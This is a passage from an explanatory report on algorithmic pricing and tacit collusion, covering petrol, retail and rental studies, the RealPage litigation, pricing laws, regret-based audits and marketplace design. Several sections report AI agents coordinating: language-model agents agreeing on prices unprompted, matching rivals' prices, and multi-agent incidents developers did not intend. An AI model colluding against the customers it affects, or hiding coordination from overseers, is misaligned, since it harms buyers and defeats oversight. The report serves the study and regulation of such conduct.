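The analysis is weakest in assuming that only the software explains the effects, since a headquarters that promotes new software might change its pricing policy at the same time. A working paper version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), repeated the analysis using the quality of local broadband, which the software needs, instead of the brand. The effects were similar but somewhat larger, which makes a change in brand policy a less likely explanation.

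### Margins rose only where every rival adopted

The software did not raise margins at stations with no competitors. This suggests that it raised margins elsewhere by affecting competition. If it had done so only by, for example, working out that commuters care less about price in the morning, stations with no competitors should have gained as well.

| Stations in the local market | Effect on margins |
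|---|---|
| **One station, which adopts** | No increase |
| **Two or three, of which only some adopt** | No increase |
| **Two or three, all of which adopt** | Up by 30 to 40% |

The last row gives a range because summaries of the study differ. Clark and Ershov report that margins rose almost 40% compared with markets where no station adopted algorithmic pricing, while MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the notice for a talk by Ershov, gives 30%. Pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage because the margin is only a small part of what drivers pay.

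Margins also move for reasons unrelated to software. DICE, a competition research institute in Düsseldorf, reports that German petrol margins have risen by about six cents a litre since a new fuel price regulation took effect in 2026. Such a change would affect stations with and without software, so it couldn't produce the pattern in the table.

### What the stations' software was doing

Assad and colleagues measured the higher margins directly, but they had to infer the strategy behind them. The most direct evidence for that strategy comes from markets where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing. Stations there became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to answer a price rise. The method accounts for part of this finding, because a quicker response to competitors was one of the signs used to identify adopters. It does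 not account for the difference between cuts and rises, which one would expect from sellers that deter undercutting.

It doesn't prove punishment, though, because a seller that cares only about its current profit will also lower its price somewhat after a rival's cut, as Tran and Yu showed for simulated markets. Nobody knows what the most profitable reply would have been at each German station, so it's impossible to say whether the stations cut their prices by more than that.

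The timing is suggestive too. In the 2021 working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs were gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) also reports a learning curve that matches the simulations of Calvano and colleagues.

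The match is only rough, because Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 rounds on average. A station that changed its price 20 times a day would take 116 years to complete that many. The stations' software must have learned in a different way, and Clark and Ershov note that such programs start by training on past data. People could also have caused the delay, if managers took months to trust the software or the supplier kept adjusting it. A fixed rule of matching every price cut would probably have had some effect sooner, so the delay suggests that either the software or the people using it were learning.

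The German effect is also smaller than the one in the simulations. In Calvano and colleagues' market, two sellers charging 1.78 have a margin about two-thirds above the competitive level. But the German figure measures the rise from stations' earlier prices, which may not have been competitive. The authorities introduced price reporting in 2013 partly because they suspected tacit collusion.

The need for every rival to adopt fits the simulations better. Keppo and colleagues, for example, found much lower prices when a patient language model faced a different kind of seller. This need also limits the harm while adoption is low. If 20% of stations adopt independently of each other, both stations adopt in only 4% of two-station markets. People may also choose not to adopt. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants decided whether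 to use a pricing algorithm, and finds only limited evidence that the algorithm promoted collusion.

The German results have another possible explanation. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations had the same supplier, their margins might have risen because one company's program was setting both prices, without two separate programs learning to deter each other. The price records don't show whose software each station used, so Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software.

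### How a fast response raises prices without punishment

Online shops can respond to each other faster than petrol stations. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied five large American online retailers. Some updated their prices weekly, some daily and some within an hour, and the faster ones reacted to the slower ones' price changes. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown add that the faster retailers charged substantially less than the slower ones, but that their speed may have raised everybody's prices.

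An example shows how this can happen. Two shops sell similar products that cost each of them $10 a unit. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = 168 − 20(p₁ − 10) + 10(p₂ − 10)

and the second one's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. A shop that raises its price by $1 loses 20 customers, and 10 of them go to the other shop. If the shops set their prices at the same time, each charges $15.60 in the Nash equilibrium.

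Now suppose that one shop, Slow, sets its price once a week, while the other, Fast, can respond at any moment. Fast always charges whatever earns it the most given Slow's price, so it cuts its price by 25 cents for every dollar Slow cuts. Slow therefore gains only 17.5 customers from a $1 cut instead of 20. This makes cutting less attractive, so Slow charges more.

| | Prices set at the same time | Fast responds to Slow |
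|---|---|---|
| **Slow's price** | $15.60 | $16.00 |
| **Fast's price** | $15.60 | $15.70 |
| **Slow's profit** | $627 | $630 |
| **Fast's profit** | $627 | $650 |

Fast charges less than Slow, but customers of both shops pay more than before. Fast isn't punishing Slow, since it never gives up profit to hurt it. The effect is small here because half of the customers who leave a shop buy from neither. If 90% of them went to the other shop, Slow's margin would rise by 34% instead of 7%.

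A cruder rule can raise prices further. If Fast's program matches Slow's price, Slow can't win any customers from Fast by cutting its price, and its best price is $18.40, the same price a single owner of both shops would choose. Fast could then earn more for a while by undercutting Slow, so this works only if Slow expects Fast to stick to the rule. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, the US Federal Trade Commission alleges in a lawsuit that Amazon used an algorithm to find products whose prices rivals tended to match, and then raised those prices. Amazon rejects the allegations.

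Brown and MacKay observed how quickly the retailers responded and how much their prices differed. Their conclusion that all prices can end up higher comes from their model. Fast retailers might also be cheaper because they have lower costs. The mechanism in the model probably doesn't explain the German results on its own, because one fast seller is enough to raise prices in the model, while in Germany adoption by one seller made no difference when its rivals hadn't adopted.

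### Price wars and resets

Automatic pricing can also lower prices at first. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (2026) examined online sellers before and after they began using repricing tools. The sellers cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%.

The companies that make these tools responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose one seller always charges slightly less than its rival. The rival follows the price down from $16 to $12, then jumps back to $16. The first seller's program then raises its price to just under $16, where it is still cheaper than the rival and earns more on each sale. If the price falls steadily each time, it averages about $14, even though each unit costs $10 and the sellers constantly undercut each other. Musolff found that resetting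 worked on real competitors. A regulator who saw only the frequent price cuts might conclude that the market was highly competitive.

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, found that learning programs can also coordinate on lower prices where shoppers have difficulty comparing products. Sellers on Amazon bid against each other for advertising, and programs that learn to bid less have lower costs.

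### Forecasting and coordination in rents

Many American landlords use rent-recommendation software, often from the same supplier. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected data on which management companies adopted such software and on rents and occupancy in individual buildings from 2005 to 2019.

Some of the findings look like better forecasting. Landlords with the software charged less than others in downturns and more in recoveries, as a landlord would if it noticed changes in demand sooner. Landlords that were only working together to keep rents up would have little reason to cut them faster than their competitors in a downturn.

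Other results point to coordination. As the software spread, the landlords who used it charged higher rents and left more apartments empty. But Calder-Wang and Kim point out in a presentation of the study that rising costs could have the same effect. They therefore estimated how renters choose between buildings and tested which theory of landlords' behaviour fitted the data better.

The theories differ in how a landlord counts lost tenants. Suppose a building would lose ten tenants by raising its rent, and three of them would move to another building that uses the same software. A landlord acting alone counts all ten as lost. If the landlords of the two buildings maximise their joint profit, they count only seven, so a higher rent is worthwhile. The test supported joint profit maximisation among users of the same software. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that this added an average of $25 a month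 to the rent of 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year.

The $25 estimate depends on the model of demand, because nobody observed what the same apartments would have cost without coordination. Doane, Froeb and colleagues, who are sceptical of the lawsuits over rental software, put the best published estimate at about 1.5% of rent, far below the overcharges of 10% or more that are typical of cartels. The two figures are compatible, since $25 is 1.5% of a rent of about $1,670. A small percentage can still add up to a large sum when one supplier's software covers millions of homes.

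Sharing data can also change rents without collusion, since each landlord may change its rent in its own interest after learning more about demand. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this "information effect" from a "collusion effect" using a version of correlated equilibrium, the idea behind the traffic light in chicken. This concept suits software that recommends a rent to each landlord, because researchers can use it to test whether a landlord acting alone would want to follow the recommendation.

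The rental studies provide little evidence about programs that learn to collude independently, because a supplier that sets or recommends prices for several competitors is closer to the mediators in CoopEval.

### Language models in real trade

The petrol and rental data end before companies began using language models as agents. Researchers therefore know far more about how language models set prices in simulated markets than in real ones. *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (Thiemann, 2025), a note for the OECD, lists the effects of AI agents among questions for future research. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes cases outside trade in which agents coordinated in ways their developers did not intend.

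Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the closest thing to a field experiment, a week-long marketplace among the company's own staff. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents listed items, haggled and closed 186 deals without consulting anyone. The deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

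Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences given the median price of $12. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

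This is evidence about bargaining power, since a better negotiator gets more of the gain from a deal. Anthropic doesn't report any collusion among the agents.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, since they rated their deals just as fair as people with Opus rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That sample is too small to show much, since a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference.

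Participants exchanged goods based on the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets, so the price differences between the models come from deals that nobody carried out. The participants were also colleagues, and some had asked their agents to be nice. Others told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on the prices they paid as buyers, or on the prices they got as sellers once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. If the same holds in ordinary commerce, a customer with a weaker agent won't get prices as good as a stronger agent would by telling it to bargain harder.

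## Auditing, market design and competition law

A cartel and a group of patient sellers who watch each other can charge the same price, but in most countries only the cartel breaks the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. Neither law forbids a high price in itself. The owners of the two shops that can charge $16 or $14 could go to prison in the US for agreeing to charge $16, but they do nothing illegal if each charges $16 because they expect the other to retaliate against a price cut.

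Lawyers have argued for decades about whether the law should treat tacit collusion as an agreement. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, thought it was one, in which one seller makes an offer by raising its price and the others accept by matching it. Donald Turner, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, objected that there was no workable remedy. A judge can't order a shop to ignore its rival's prices, and is badly placed to work out a reasonable price. US courts infer an agreement from matching prices only if there is further evidence, which lawyers call "plus factors". An example is a landlord raising rents even though this leaves apartments empty, which is usually against the landlord's interest unless other landlords do the same.

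### Agreements that software carries out

The law is clearest when sellers agree on prices and use software to stick to them, which is illegal. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a man who sold posters on Amazon with fixing prices. He had agreed on prices with competitors and written code that made his pricing software follow the agreement, and he pleaded guilty. Such agreements can still be hard to find, but the code may help because it records what the sellers meant to do.

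### Rivals that use the same supplier

Many of the lawsuits are about competitors that get price recommendations from one supplier. Lawyers compare this to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Every customer has a contract with the supplier, so the dispute is usually about whether there is also a "rim", an agreement among the customers themselves.

Two federal judges found no sign of an agreement among hotels that used common pricing software. The hotels started using it years apart, hadn't shared data with each other directly and hadn't promised to accept its recommendations. Judges in housing cases have been more willing to infer an agreement. They pointed out that landlords gave confidential data to a supplier they knew was advising their competitors, and raised rents even when apartments stood empty. According to Bloomberg Law's *Yardi Systems Loses Bid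 to Toss Algorithm Price-Fixing Suit* (2024), one judge accepted that such conduct could be illegal "per se", meaning that plaintiffs must prove the agreement but not its effect on competition.

How much control the landlords kept over pricing can also matter. Koenig (2026), in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*, reports that New Jersey's claims survived because the state alleged that all but one landlord had largely handed over its pricing decisions. These rulings decide only that the alleged conduct would be illegal if the allegations are true.

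### The case against RealPage

RealPage is the largest US supplier of rent-setting software for apartment buildings. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and later added six landlords as defendants. The plaintiffs alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data through the software and to use it to align their rents. The federal government and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no damages under the deal and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025).

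The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms of the RealPage settlement. With narrow exceptions, RealPage can't use competitors' nonpublic data when its software recommends a rent. It can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and a court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years.

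Any limits on rent changes must also be the same for increases and decreases. If software could raise a rent by 5% a week but lower it by only 1%, an increase caused by one week of unusually high demand would take about five weeks to reverse, even if no landlord wanted to collude.

The settlement mostly covers shared data and shared features. It wouldn't stop two separate programs that use only public rents from learning not to undercut each other. The government's deals with landlords add other restrictions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge would bar the company from agreeing with a competitor, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a proposed settlement with Pinnacle that would let the government inspect the code of Pinnacle's own pricing software.

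Nine states are still suing RealPage. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reports that a court has refused to dismiss their case. Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) reports that a court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in a separate class action by renters.

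That sum is little more than a quarter of what such software added to rents each year, which Calder-Wang and Kim estimate at $1.3 billion. Their estimate may include landlords outside the lawsuit. But if it is roughly right, such payments are too small to deter landlords from doing the same again.

### California, New York and Europe

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that uses competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms. The bill originally aimed to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but legislators dropped that ban (Morgan Lewis, 2025). The final law forbids using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal, and forbids coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommendations.

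The more important change may be procedural. A complaint now only has to plausibly allege a conspiracy, without giving facts that tend to rule out independent action. This matters for algorithms because sellers hold the code and training data, and plaintiffs can usually demand them only after a court lets the case proceed. The lower standard will also let through some weak cases, which are expensive to defend.

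Two shops that use the same language model and give it each other's prices might well be using a common pricing algorithm under California's broad definition. They would break this law only if they conspired or coerced somebody.

New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, covers only housing but tries to restrict the software's use directly. One provision bars landlords from setting rents based on recommendations from software with a "coordinating function". A federal judge temporarily blocked that provision on September 29, 2026 (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). The judge held that the recommendations are commercial speech and that the provision probably doesn't fit its purpose closely enough to justify restricting them, but called the decision a "close call".

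New York had argued that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct, not protected speech, according to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026). In October the state asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request. If the ruling stands, other states may find it safer to restrict the data a pricing program uses than to restrict its recommendations.

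Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't escape liability by arguing that an algorithm chose its prices, because the algorithm remains under the firm's control, much like an employee. Competitors that exchange sensitive information through a shared pricing tool may also break the law. But the guidelines don't make tacit collusion illegal, and firms are still allowed to adapt to what they see their competitors doing.

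Under EU law, courts can find coordination on fairly little evidence. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which a booking platform had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that an agency aware of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting.

### Programs that learn separately

Even if two sellers use separate programs and share no data, the programs could learn not to undercut each other, as in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues. Neither US nor EU law clearly forbids this.

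Supporters of wider liability point out that customers lose as much as they would to a cartel. Turner's objection is also weaker for software, because a judge can't stop a manager from thinking about retaliation but could order a firm to stop using a program that retaliates. In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing programs with certain properties, such as a rule that punishes price cuts, so that courts wouldn't have to look for an agreement.

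Opponents of liability doubt that regulators could tell collusive pricing programs from competing sellers, which also respond to price cuts. A firm may not know how its program will behave with a rival's program, and a broad ban could discourage firms from responding quickly to discounts, even though quick responses often help customers. The case for liability seems strongest where a program gives up profit to punish a rival, because a competing seller would have little reason to use such a program.

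### Agents that make their own agreements

Language-model agents can also agree on prices in plain words without being told to, as in Anthropic's pricing game. Their messages look like an ordinary cartel agreement, but perhaps no person knew about them.

US companies can be liable for price fixing by employees who acted against instructions, and the European Commission's comparison of algorithms with employees suggests a similar approach in the EU. Whether courts will treat a language-model agent like an employee is largely untested. Criminal liability is harder to establish because US prosecutors have to prove intent.

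Holding the company liable gives it a reason to read its agents' messages and block such agreements, which it can do much more easily than its customers can. But liability might also punish a company that took reasonable precautions for something it couldn't foresee. One compromise would be to make the company compensate customers in every case, but fine it only if it ignored warning signs.

If companies respond by stopping their agents from sending messages, the agents might still match each other's public prices, as Anthropic's agents did, and investigators would have less evidence.

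### Auditing a seller's prices for regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that doesn't require evidence of an agreement. An auditor uses the seller's own data to estimate its swap regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others, and passes the seller if this regret is low.

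The data have to show what other prices would have earned. Suppose a shop's program normally charges $16 but has a 5% chance in each round of trying $14 instead. Its rival always charges $16. After 1,000 rounds, the record might look like this:

| Price | Rounds | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| **$16** | 950 | $3,000 |
| **$14** | 50 | $4,000 |

The program chose the 50 rounds at random, so they are a fair sample of what $14 would have earned in the others. Charging $14 instead of $16 in those other 950 rounds would have earned about $1,000 more per round, or $950,000 in total. That averages $950 a round over all 1,000 rounds, so the shop fails the audit.

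If both shops normally charge $14 and this one tries $16 in 50 rounds, it earns $2,000 a round at $14 and nothing at $16. Its only regret comes from these trials, which cost it an average of $100 a round over all rounds. The auditor must therefore tolerate some regret, or the shop must make fewer trials over time. With only five trials, though, a couple of unusual rounds could decide the result.

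The calculation deliberately ignores how the rival would have responded in later rounds, so that a shop fails the audit if it passes up $1,000 today for fear of a price war. The shop can't defend itself by showing that undercutting would have been unprofitable in the long run.

A seller might try to avoid failing an audit by never testing a lower price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* counters this by using the highest regret consistent with the data. If the shop had never tried $14, the auditor would have to assume it could have won all 1,000 customers and earned $4,000 at that price. The shop wouldn't need to test $12, because it would earn only $2,000 at that price even if it won every customer. Sellers can therefore skip testing some prices and still be audited.

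The audit can fail sellers that aren't colluding. Lee's GPT-5 Nano sellers, which overcharged and lost customers, would have had high regret. A simple comparison of each round's profits would also miss that a shop with ten units left may have a good reason not to sell them all cheaply today.

An audit based on regret can also pass markets with raised prices. In the earlier example of a slow shop and a fast one, the fast shop has no regret because it always charges the most profitable price given the slow shop's. The slow shop charges $16.00 and makes a profit of $630. If it had charged $15.63 and the fast shop's price had stayed the same, it would have earned only about $3 more. An audit that tolerates regret of 1% would pass both shops, although customers pay more than they would if the shops had set their prices at the same time.

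### Testing agents and reading their prompts

A regulator or marketplace could also test a pricing agent in a simulated market before its owner uses it. The tester could force a rival's price down and see whether the agent punishes that rival. But the result depends on which rivals the agent faces, as it did in Lee's simulations. Real competitors' agents are usually private, so the test would have to include a range of stand-ins. The tester would also have to repeat it whenever the owner changed the model or the prompt.

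Reading the prompt takes less work, and an auditor would spot an instruction to match competitors' prices or punish discounts. But the auditor would overlook much of what raised prices in simulations, such as Fish and colleagues' instruction to protect profitability.

Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two Gemini agents choose how much of two products to make. When the prompt asked for "efficient decision-making", each agent took over one product after two rounds. When the prompt told them to outperform their competitor and use aggressive tactics, they had only partly specialised by round five. The experiment was small, with ten rounds for each prompt, and the article doesn't report what customers would have paid. It shows that a harmless-looking prompt isn't enough to clear an agent of anticompetitive conduct, because the prompt leaves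 the strategy open and the model fills it in from what it has learned about business.

Jain and Kiran propose that firms disclose their prompts and test several wordings for signs of coordination. The discarded wordings may be as informative as the final one. A firm that tries 20 innocent prompts and keeps the most profitable could select for collusion without knowing it. If its records show that the chosen prompt earned more because rivals' prices also rose, the firm can't claim it had no way of knowing.

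### Platform rules that reward price cuts

Online marketplaces decide which sellers customers see first, and they can use this to make undercutting more profitable. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studied rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices.

A simplified example shows why the reward should last. Suppose the two shops earn $3,000 each per round at $16. One cuts its price to $14 and earns $4,000, and from the next round the other starts a permanent price war in which nobody earns anything. The threat of a price war deters the cut if δ is at least 0.25. Now suppose that the platform shows customers only the shop that cut its price for ten rounds, whatever the other one charges. That shop earns $4,000 in each of these rounds, so collusion survives only if

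3,000 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4,000 × (1 − δ¹⁰) / (1 − δ), that is, if δ¹⁰ ≥ 1/4

The threshold rises to about 0.87. If the shop keeps its position for as long as it charges $14, the price cut is worthwhile at any δ, because the rival can no longer punish it.

Johnson and colleagues showed in theory that such rules can help customers even if sellers are extremely patient and want to collude. In their simulations with Q-learning programs, the platform sometimes had to consider past prices and treat sellers unequally to get this benefit. But such rules also hide sellers that some customers would have preferred, and a platform that takes a percentage of each sale may not want lower prices. Nor can they help where no platform controls what customers see, as with petrol stations.

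### Helping agents cooperate without helping them collude

Memory, identity, communication and enforceable contracts can all help agents cooperate, but sellers can also use them to run a cartel. A designer therefore has to decide which agents get each one, and for what purpose.

In a marketplace where restaurants' agents buy food from wholesalers' agents, the designer wants the wholesalers to deliver on time and share refrigerated vans, but also to compete on price.

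| | What the marketplace allows | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory** | Restaurants see each wholesaler's delivery record | Wholesalers can't see each other's past prices |
| **Identity** | Restaurants know who is making an offer | Wholesalers don't know who else is |
| **Communication** | Restaurants and wholesalers can send each other messages | Wholesalers can contact each other only through a form for booking van space |
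| **Contracts** | The marketplace enforces penalties for late deliveries and unpaid van fees | It rejects contracts between wholesalers that depend on prices or sales |

If a wholesaler saves $40 by delivering late, a $60 penalty is enough to make it deliver on time. A penalty for undercutting could hold a cartel together in the same way, so the marketplace has to check what triggers each payment.

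Hiding prices makes undercutting harder to detect. But as in the earlier model of price wars that nobody started, hiding them makes little difference if sales rarely fall for other reasons. Restaurants order regularly, so a wholesaler that suddenly loses a customer can guess that a rival undercut it.

Some information will also leak, since a restaurant may show one wholesaler's offer to another to get a better deal. Wholesalers could disguise cartel payments as van fees, and two that use the same model might even start with the same high price without any contact. The marketplace could keep a full record, hidden from the wholesalers, of offers and van fees for an auditor to check.

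The restrictions would also block some useful deals. For example, two small wholesalers might need to discuss prices to bid together for a hospital's order that neither could fill alone. The marketplace could allow such a bid if the hospital asks for it, and limit the wholesalers' messages and contract to that order.
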